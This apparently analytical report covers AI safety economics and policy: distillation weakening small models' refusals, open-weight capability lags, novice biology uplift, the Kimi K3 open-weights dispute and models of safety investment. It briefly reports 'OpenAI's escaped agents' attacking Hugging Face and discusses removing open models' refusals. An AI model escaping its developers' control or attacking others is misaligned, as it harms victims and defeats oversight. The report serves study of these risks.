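Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to use distillation to pass a strong model's good behaviour on to small ones. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful or risky prompts in ten languages, trained three small models on its answers, and then tested those models on 3,150 other prompts.

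| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The training made Gemma four times as likely to give an unsafe answer, although its teacher did so only 3.1% of the time. Qwen got slightly worse. Llama's rate of unsafe answers changed too little to distinguish from chance, but it gave fewer safe answers and more that made no sense. The models' scores in school mathematics also fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points.

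Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the examples. About a third of o1-mini's answers were borderline cases, in which it discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A small model that imitates such answers may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed these examples, the damage shrank or reversed, and two models ended up safer than at the start. But the mathematics scores stayed lower, which gives a developer who competes on benchmarks a reason to skip this kind of training.

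Size doesn't explain these results well. Before the training, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma gave unsafe answers less than half as often as Llama, which is four times its size. Afterwards, Gemma was the least safe of the three. In tests on larger models, the same training raised the unsafe rate by 6.8 percentage points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and by 0.9 points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

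The experiment shows that a model distilled from a safe teacher can still be unsafe, but it covers only one use of distillation. Zhang and colleagues started with finished models and adjusted a number of parameters equal to about 0.5% of each model's total, whereas a company building a cheap model usually distils abilities such as coding and adds safety training separately.

Safety also varied with the language of the request. Before any distillation, Llama gave unsafe answers to 8.6% of prompts in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, but to 20.2% of those in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For o1-mini, the rates were 2.6% and 4.1%. Speakers of languages with little written material may therefore get cheap models that are less safe as well as less useful.

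The evidence on quantisation is less clear. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *MOMAT* that quantisation leaves models far more open to misuse, because rounding the numbers blurs the differences a model relies on to recognise a harmful request. They were presenting a system to protect quantised models, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. Pal cites research in which 4-bit quantisation usually changed refusals only mildly, and less than pruning (removing parts of the model) did. The best test would give one model the same requests at full and reduced precision, which Pal did not do.

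Where people run a quantised model may matter more for safety than the quantisation itself. A compressed model on a phone or a school computer usually runs with no separate filter to check requests and nobody watching for abuse. Li and colleagues show that a local filter can be small. Theirs uses a detector with about a million parameters and another model with 0.3 billion parameters, a tenth of the number the small Qwen 3.5 model uses for each token.

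### Size or effort?

Pal's Qwen results are the best evidence that size itself matters, because Alibaba made all three models, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. Very small models probably have trouble recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. But size may not explain the whole gap, since a company may spend less time on the safety of its smallest models, and the use of 4-bit versions may have made these models look worse.

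Among the cheap models that businesses buy in late 2026, the developer's effort on safety seems to explain more of the difference in behaviour than price or size does. Models of similar price or size behave very differently, and newer models from the same company often behave better. OpenAI's Sol and Terra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 behave about as well as models that cost much more, or better, while Grok 4.7 and several open-weight models do far worse. Phi shows that a careful developer can make even a model with under 4 billion parameters fairly hard to misuse. This evidence is indirect, because companies rarely publish how many people and how much computing they devote to a model's safety.

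The original developer's safety work may not last, however. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model can weaken its safety without meaning to, as Zhang and colleagues did while trying to improve it. They noticed because they retested the models, and every published variant of a model like Qwen would need its own tests to catch such a change.

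## How quickly dangerous capabilities reach everyone

Retesting catches accidental damage to a model's safety, but someone who wants to do harm can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The danger they pose depends largely on how capable a model they can get, and the models available to them become more capable every year as AI gets cheaper.

### Why the leaders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this process with one equation:

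p = f(i)

Here i is what a developer spends on computing to train a model, p is the model's performance, and f is how efficiently that money turns into performance. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same i gives a higher p each year.

A fixed level of AI performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys better performance over time, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few large companies and spread from there.

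Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model that can break into a typical company's network, and the cost falls tenfold a year. The table also shows a slower fall of 4.3-fold a year, which combines a threefold improvement in training methods with a 30% fall in the price of computing.

| Who | Training budget | Wait if the cost falls 10-fold a year | Wait if it falls 4.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
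| Leading developer | $100 million | None | None |
| Smaller company | $10 million | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| Small group | $100,000 | 3 years | 4.7 years |
| Individual | $1,000 | 5 years | 7.9 years |

At the faster rate, a developer that still spends $100 million after a year can train a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use this advantage for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But a better model protects people from the older capability only if somebody uses it to build defences and other people install them.

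Open weights remove most of the wait, because a person who downloads a model pays nothing for its training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of running models through a long simulated cyberattack. One attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Instead of waiting five years, the individual in the table would wait only until a developer published the weights of a model that good.

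### How far behind open models are

Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months in early 2026. Epoch AI had estimated three months in October 2025. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June. It rated the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

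In AISI's separate tests of cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag behind closed models had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months. Because the two organisations' tests differ, these figures don't show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

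As of August 2025, when Epoch AI last measured the gap, models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
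| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one gaming card, general capability | 6 to 12 months |

The real lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into one of nearly eight months. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about small models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

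Past lags are also a poor guide to how soon open models will match a sudden jump. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber skills that AISI had seen. AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat them. If Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model was at the level closed models had reached in January or February, before those advances.

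Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it at home, because even at 4 bits per parameter it would fill the memory of about 44 top gaming cards. Most people who want to use it must rent chips from a company, which can refuse them. That check disappears once a model with the same abilities fits on one card at home. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that the abilities of GLM-5.2 will fit on one card in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, so its abilities would take about two years to get from the frontier to a home computer. This forecast is slower than the pace Epoch AI has measured, even though Osman's company promotes local AI.

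### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and reaching everyone an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability. A government can watch the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, but the number of people who can get a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, grows every year.

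Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting the spread of AI blocks good uses as well as bad ones.

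The time defenders have to prepare can be much shorter than the lag between closed and open models. Suppose an open model matches a closed one after six months, testers take two months to recognise that the closed model is dangerous, and defenders then need nine months to prepare. They have only four, so people are exposed for five months. If testers had recognised the danger before release and the open developer had waited another three months, the defences would have been ready in time. Toner recommends both better forecasting of specific capabilities and limited delays to wide release.

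Toner also worries that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much more capable. Something close to this happened two months after GLM-5.2 came out, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which used the same base model. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), "every gain comes from post-training". Others who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have attempted something similar, given enough skill and computing power. Distillation also shortens the buffer, because a follower can learn from a frontier model as soon as it goes on sale.

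Defences can also take too long. Toner admits that overhauling security at power companies or hospitals may be extremely difficult, and that the approach could fail if AI advances fast enough to create several new threats at once.

### Can a novice use the knowledge?

Models answer written biology questions very well. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result doesn't show whether a beginner with such a model could do the work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

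In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks chosen to stand in for the stages of making a virus.

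Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

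The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one. Participants were also given materials and equipment and did not have to combine the stages, so the tasks were easier than carrying out a real project.

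Later evidence makes the result less reassuring. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so novices' lack of practical skill may be less of a safeguard than the original result suggested. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn biosecurity specialists against relying on attackers' inexperience.

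The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity-related questions as novices with only the internet. More accurate answers don't guarantee success in lab work, as the laboratory trial showed. A repeat of that trial with current models would be far more informative than another written test.

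A larger effect of AI on laboratory skill would not raise the danger in proportion, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling is still a large increase in the risk of an event that could kill millions of people.

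### Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

These arguments became a political dispute in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. In tests by Arena, the company behind the LMArena votes, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which builds what users see. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). US officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. In April, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

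*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 23, 2026), the first government test of K3's hacking ability, found the model well below the frontier. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. When the testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software, it never gained full control, while the best models did about 20 times. But K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies to small and badly protected companies.

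The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. On July 24, a coalition of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter opposing restrictions. Willison counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined that weekend, despite Dean Ball's criticism of open weights in July. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

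The letter cites the familiar benefits of access and competition. On safety, it claims that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and that outsiders can find and fix an open model's weaknesses but can't always detect a closed model's failures. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

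In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, Dario Amodei denies that the company ever wanted a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that they widen access and give customers more control. He also thinks a ban on Chinese models would restrict legitimate US businesses, which are unlikely to include the terrorists and criminals it is meant to stop. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and such a government could keep its best model secret.

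Amodei rejects the letter's two safety claims as general rules. He thinks it is at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more than defenders, and that open weights will make safeguards harder to build. He asks for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Nvidia and Amazon have a financial interest too, since they sell the chips and computing that open models run on. Both sides' claims therefore need checking against the evidence, which differs between cyberattacks and biology.

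### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

The letter's case is strongest here, because attackers and the people who can repair software use the same skill to find flaws. Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in software on a million computers. If open models can find it six months later, and 90% of the computers have the repair by then, 100,000 remain exposed. If everyone gets the capability on the same day, all one million are exposed at first.

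Defenders already benefit from open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. An organisation that can't send sensitive data to another company may have no alternative to an open model.

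But many defenders are slow. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A security fix can even help attackers if it becomes public before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

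Wide access therefore probably helps organisations with good security staff and hurts those that update their systems late. The letter is right that defenders need strong models, but they don't all need open ones. A closed developer can give trusted defenders its best model first and withhold the riskiest functions from everyone else. That head start helps most with flaws that defenders can fix quickly.

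### Attack and defence in biology

Software makers can send a fix to a billion devices, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people in clinics. Even the first covid vaccines, which were extraordinarily fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, and much of the world waited longer. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that takes years to defend against. Pilz and colleagues also named biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour attackers, even when defenders have better models.

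Defenders have some protection against biological attacks that they lack in cybersecurity. A criminal can copy a cyberattack at almost no cost, but a biological attack requires materials and laboratory work, and most novices in the 2025 trial failed at the laboratory work with or without AI. Governments can build on this protection with the measures Toner suggests: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. None of these measures requires public access to a frontier model.

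Wide access could still help legitimate biologists develop treatments. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. But most of that benefit doesn't depend on giving everyone the rare knowledge that would help with a weapon, and the developer of a closed model can offer help with routine work separately from that knowledge. Open models are currently less cautious. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models did, and anyone who runs it on their own computers can get around its blocks.

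Current evidence supports Amodei's doubt about wide access more strongly for biology than for cybersecurity. It is much less certain how soon the danger will become serious. AISI cautions that its estimate that open models lag by 4 to 7 months covers only cyber skills, so it is not grounds for assuming that open models will match the better biological advice of 2026 that quickly.

### Testing before a release that can't be undone

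Delay is more valuable before an open release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling $100 billion of damage. Six months of testing would reveal whether it does, but the delay would cost the public $2 billion in lost benefits. With open weights, the expected damage from immediate release is $5 billion, so testing first is worthwhile. If the model were closed and the developer could withdraw it after a tenth of the damage, the expected damage would be $0.5 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay.

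Two objections to this reasoning are fair. Thieves can steal closed weights, and nobody can recall stolen weights either. Holding back one open model also achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. The second objection didn't apply to K3, which was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. But TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so it would apply to a later model of the same ability.

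Amodei's proposal deals with these cases better than a ban on open weights would. A small model with no dangerous abilities would be exempt however its developer released it, and a dangerous closed model would also have to pass testing. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews covered certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones, which most need testing before release.

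A useful test of an open model would have to cover what users can do with it after release. Testers would need to remove its refusals and train it further, since GLM-5.3 shows that additional training can add a lot of capability. They would also need authority over developers in other countries. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest, but Moonshot could publish K3 without US approval.

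The access effect also makes any fixed threshold harder to enforce over time. In the example that began at $100 million, testers would deal with a handful of developers in the first year. After three years, any group with $100,000 could train the same model, and most of those groups would be hard to find. Mandatory testing can lengthen the adaptation buffer while few developers can reach a capability, but the defences have to be in place before many more can reach it.

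## When competition makes firms spend less on safety, and when more

Amodei's proposal would make testing mandatory, but according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in February 2026. A developer that does safety work by choice needs the money for it and a reason to spend it, and price competition can affect both.

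Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million and would save the developer $15 million in accidents and lost customers. A developer interested only in profit would buy it, and one without the cash would have a good case for a loan. Now suppose the system would save the developer only $2 million but would save hospitals and other outsiders $100 million. The same developer would turn it down, even with billions in the bank. A much poorer developer would have to buy it if the law or a large customer required it.

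A developer's wealth matters more to its safety spending when it can't borrow, perhaps because lenders can't judge whether its system works. Wealth also matters when its leaders want to protect outsiders for reasons other than profit, since they can only spend what the company earns or raises. Extra profit pays for this kind of safety work only if someone in the company already wants to do it.

### The price at which care pays

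Thin margins can also weaken a developer's reason to be careful. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded that when buyers can't check quality before they pay and no court enforces the seller's promises, a seller will stay honest only if it expects to earn more profit from future sales than from cheating. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the price needed to provide that profit.

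Suppose it costs a developer c_H = $1.20 to supply a million tokens carefully, with a filter on every request and staff watching for abuse, and c_L = $1.00 to supply them carelessly. The developer charges a price p either way. Customers can't see the difference when they buy, but if the developer was careless, they find out one period later and all leave for good.

A careless developer saves c_H − c_L, or $0.20, until customers notice. After that it loses the profit of p − c_H that it would have earned in every later period. If r is the interest rate over the time customers need to notice, all that future profit is worth (p − c_H) ÷ r today. Staying careful is the better choice if

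(p − c_H) ÷ r ≥ c_H − c_L

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L)

The lowest price that keeps the developer careful is $1.22 at r = 0.1 and $1.30 at r = 0.5. If money earns 10% a year, r = 0.1 means customers take one year to notice carelessness, and r = 0.5 means they take a little over four years.

Customers may also never notice carelessness. Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after using a product. If customers notice carelessness in only one year out of ten on average, the developer behaves as if r were ten times as high.

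| When customers find out | r | Lowest price at which care pays | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a month | 0.008 | $1.202 | 0.1% |
| After a year | 0.1 | $1.22 | 1.6% |
| After a little over four years | 0.5 | $1.30 | 7.7% |
| 1-in-10 chance each year | 1.0 | $1.40 | 14.3% |

At a price of $1.20, the developer covers the cost of care but has no future profit to lose, so it gains by being careless no matter how quickly customers notice. Klein and Leffler point out that buyers who understand this won't pay more than $1.00. Careful service then disappears from the market, even though customers might have been willing to pay $1.22 for it.

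The margins in the first two rows are small, though. A developer whose margin fell from 50% to 10% in a price war would still have plenty of reason to avoid mistakes that customers notice within a year. The danger comes when prices get very close to cost, or when mistakes stay hidden for a long time.

Competition doesn't necessarily remove the premium. In Shapiro's analysis, a new seller has no reputation, so buyers pay it only $1.00 while it proves itself. It loses $0.20 in the first year and earns $0.02 a year afterwards, which is a 10% return on the loss. That is no better than the return on other investments, so new sellers have no reason to enter and drive the price down. An established seller could cut its price to $1.21, but well-informed buyers would conclude that it no longer had enough to lose.

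*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) criticises Klein and Leffler's argument because it relies on consumers knowing what it costs firms to produce. Few buyers of AI know this. A customer who sees tokens on sale for $0.10 can't easily tell whether the seller has an efficient small model or has stopped checking for abuse.

Klein and Leffler measure a firm's margin as the price minus the costs it could avoid by leaving the market, which differs from the profit in its accounts. Money already spent on training can't be avoided, so Anthropic's 85% gross margin is a better guide to what it has to lose than its third-quarter loss. If its customers left, it would also still owe rent on the computing contracts it can't cancel. A company that runs somebody else's open-weight model on chips rented by the hour, and charges just above the rent, has far less to lose.

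### Harm that customers don't notice

A developer's concern for its reputation does little to protect people who are not its customers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal is a satisfied customer, and the hospital can't penalise the developer by cancelling a subscription it doesn't have. The criminal may have chosen the model because its developer is careless. Other customers might leave after reading about the attack, but many will stay if the model still works well for them at a good price.

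Competition gives firms too little reason to prevent rare disasters, even when customers would care about them. Suppose carelessness matters only in unusual circumstances, so it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of coming to light each year. At a 10% annual interest rate, care is more profitable than carelessness only if the firm can charge at least $21.20, nearly 18 times the cost of careful service. No competitive market would sustain such a price. Shapiro (1982) reached a similar conclusion for ordinary products in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*. Sellers benefit from a good reputation only after a delay, so quality settles below the level they would choose if buyers could see it.

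Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers can identify the firm that cheated. Otherwise, they noted, the whole industry loses sales, and each firm bears only part of the loss caused by its own carelessness. This problem is likely with open-weight models. When a modified copy running on another company's computers gives dangerous advice, the fault could lie with the original developer, whoever modified the model or the company running it.

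Fast progress also weakens the incentive to take care. The formula assumes that a careful seller keeps its customers forever, but AI customers often move to a better or cheaper model. If there is an even chance each year that they will leave even a careful seller, future profits are worth much less today, and the lowest price at which care is profitable rises from $1.22 to $1.44. Easy switching, which makes models more like a commodity, lets customers punish a careless developer quickly but also makes a careful developer less sure of future profits.

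A developer's profit margin, then, can help pay for preventing harm to outsiders, but it gives the developer little commercial reason to do so.

### How a model developer and its customers share the work

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a more detailed theory of a common arrangement in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

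The developer and the agencies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the developer for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and the market determines their prices.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and foresees how the others will respond. Only the agencies pay for accidents, but they will pay more for a safer model, so the developer has a reason to prevent accidents.

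Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples somebody collects for it. An agency's cost per sale is

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the number of examples the agency collects and n the number the developer collects. The constant a is what each sale would cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when there has been almost no safety training. A higher β means that training reduces accidents faster. The last constant, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and allows for the developer's examples being less relevant to travel agencies than their own. If ρ is 0.5, then 900 of the developer's examples are worth 30 of an agency's.

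With b at $0.10 and β at 1, accidents cost $0.01 per sale after the equivalent of 10 examples and $0.001 after 100. Each further example helps less, so at some point another one costs more than it saves. Tsoy shows that an agency stops when the total reaches

k_m = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of an example and A is the profit an agency loses for each $1 increase in its cost per sale. A depends on how much the agency sells and on how many customers it would lose to rivals if its costs rose.

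Suppose A is 1,000,000 and λ is $10. The agency's target is then the square root of 10,000, or 100 examples. If the developer has already supplied the equivalent of 30, the agency adds 70. If the developer has supplied the equivalent of 120, the agency adds none. The agency adds fewer examples when the developer supplies more, but the total never falls as a result.

If A, the money at stake, halves, the target falls by 29%, to 71 examples. Safety investment falls proportionally less than the money at stake because the first examples prevent so many accidents that they are worth collecting even for a small business.

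### What more competition does in Tsoy's theory

Competition changes A in two ways. Each agency makes fewer sales at a lower margin, so it has less profit to protect. But customers also become quicker to leave an agency whose costs, and therefore prices, are higher than its rivals'. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with β set to 1 and products as moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Profit per sale and the safety targets are shown relative to those of an agency in a market of two.

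| Competing agencies | Profit per sale | Each agency's safety target | Target that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 63 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 38 | 67 | 33 |

In each row, the agencies aim for more safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Taking customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so a cartel of agencies would spend less on safety.

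However, the target falls by a third down the table, as the number of agencies rises from two to ten. This would raise accidents per sale by half if the agencies did all the safety training themselves. Competition can thus make firms spend more on safety than their industry would like, but less than they would with fewer rivals.

The developer's investment can reverse this fall. One round of safety training benefits every agency that uses the model, so its value to the developer grows with the number of agencies. With enough agencies, the developer invests beyond the level they would aim for themselves, and they stop investing in safety. Adding agencies therefore reduces total safety investment when there are few of them, but can increase it when there are many.

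Even so, the developer may invest too little. Suppose $100 of safety training would save each of ten agencies $30, or $300 in total, but the developer can bargain for only 30% of this in higher fees. It would get back $90 and lose $10, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would have paid the full $100 between them, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has decided.

Tsoy finds that the developer earns more and invests more in safety if it charges a fixed subscription instead of a price per token. A per-token price above cost leads the agencies to sell less, which leaves less business for safer AI to benefit.

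Cheaper inference affects safety differently from competition. When the model costs less to run, each agency sells more at a higher margin, so it has more to lose from accidents. Suppose the most anyone would pay for the product is $1.00, and the cost of supplying it with perfectly safe AI falls from $0.60 to $0.40. The gap between these amounts, A, rises by half, and each agency's safety target rises by 22%. In Tsoy's theory, lower inference costs never reduce total safety investment, so cheap AI threatens safety only if its price has fallen for some other reason.

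### Several developers and open weights

Tsoy's main analysis has only one developer, so it can't represent a price war between OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. An appendix sketches the case with several developers. If customers could switch at no cost, price competition (Bertrand competition) would eliminate the developers' profits, and they would leave the market until one remained. Anything that makes switching costly, such as software that an agency has built around one model, prevents this.

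With switching costs, the agencies pay lower fees, but neither they nor the developers invest less in safety. A rival's offer allows an agency to demand a discount regardless of how much safety training the developer has done. The training still raises the model's value, and the developer still collects the same share of that increase.

This is the most encouraging part of the theory for supporters of commoditisation, because it means lower profits needn't lead to less safety work. But the conclusion holds only if developers stay in business and can pay for the training before they earn anything from it.

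The threat of a new competitor also reduces fees. To win over one agency, a new developer would need that agency to cover the whole cost of its safety training, while the established developer can spread the same cost over all its customers. Tsoy concludes that the established developer can still make a profit if it has enough customers.

Open-weight models have a similar effect as long as the agencies only use them as a bargaining chip. If the agencies adopt one, total safety investment is generally lower, because nobody does the training that would benefit all of them. Suppose each agency's target is 100 examples and a closed developer would have supplied the equivalent of 150. With an open model, each agency stops at 100. This assumes that the open model comes with almost no safety training and that nobody pays for more on behalf of all its users, though a company like Nvidia, which profits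 when people run open models, might.

Tsoy's analysis deals with frequent, limited errors that more training data can steadily reduce, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice. Tsoy states that it does not cover catastrophic risks, and it also leaves out the race to be first with a new capability. The analysis therefore gives some reason to expect well-behaved chatbots in a competitive market, but no reason to expect adequate protection against an engineered virus.

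### Minimum standards that help, and one that backfires

A legal minimum for safety can keep sellers careful at a lower price. Suppose a law bans the cheapest and most dangerous shortcuts, raising the least the developer in the earlier example can legally spend from $1.00 to $1.10. Carelessness then saves the developer $0.10 instead of $0.20, and at r = 0.5 the lowest price at which care pays falls from $1.30 to $1.25.

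Shapiro shows that a higher minimum quality standard helps people who want good products but hurts those who would have preferred something cheaper and worse. For AI, the latter might include a school that can only afford the most basic tutor.

Fines work in a similar way. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, which extends Klein and Leffler's argument, finds that a penalty too low to make fraud unprofitable may still lead firms to prefer selling high quality at high prices. If a careless developer in the example expected to pay $0.12 in fines, it would still gain $0.08 by cheating. But the price needed to keep it careful at r = 0.5 would fall from $1.30 to $1.24, so a modest fine and a modest margin could together keep the developer careful when neither would be enough alone.

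In Tsoy's theory, minimum standards never reduce total safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market. A minimum for the travel agencies changes nothing if they already meet it. Otherwise they comply, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A minimum for the developer may lead the agencies to cut their own investment, but not by enough to lower the total. If standards are too strict, the agencies might stop using AI or the developer might withdraw it.

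Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result. They study one developer of a general-purpose model and one specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The two first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then makes the model safer, and the specialist can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each party's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

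The table gives an example in which the two share revenue equally and revenue equals the product's final level of safety.

| | No law | Minimum of 0.40 for the specialist only | Minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
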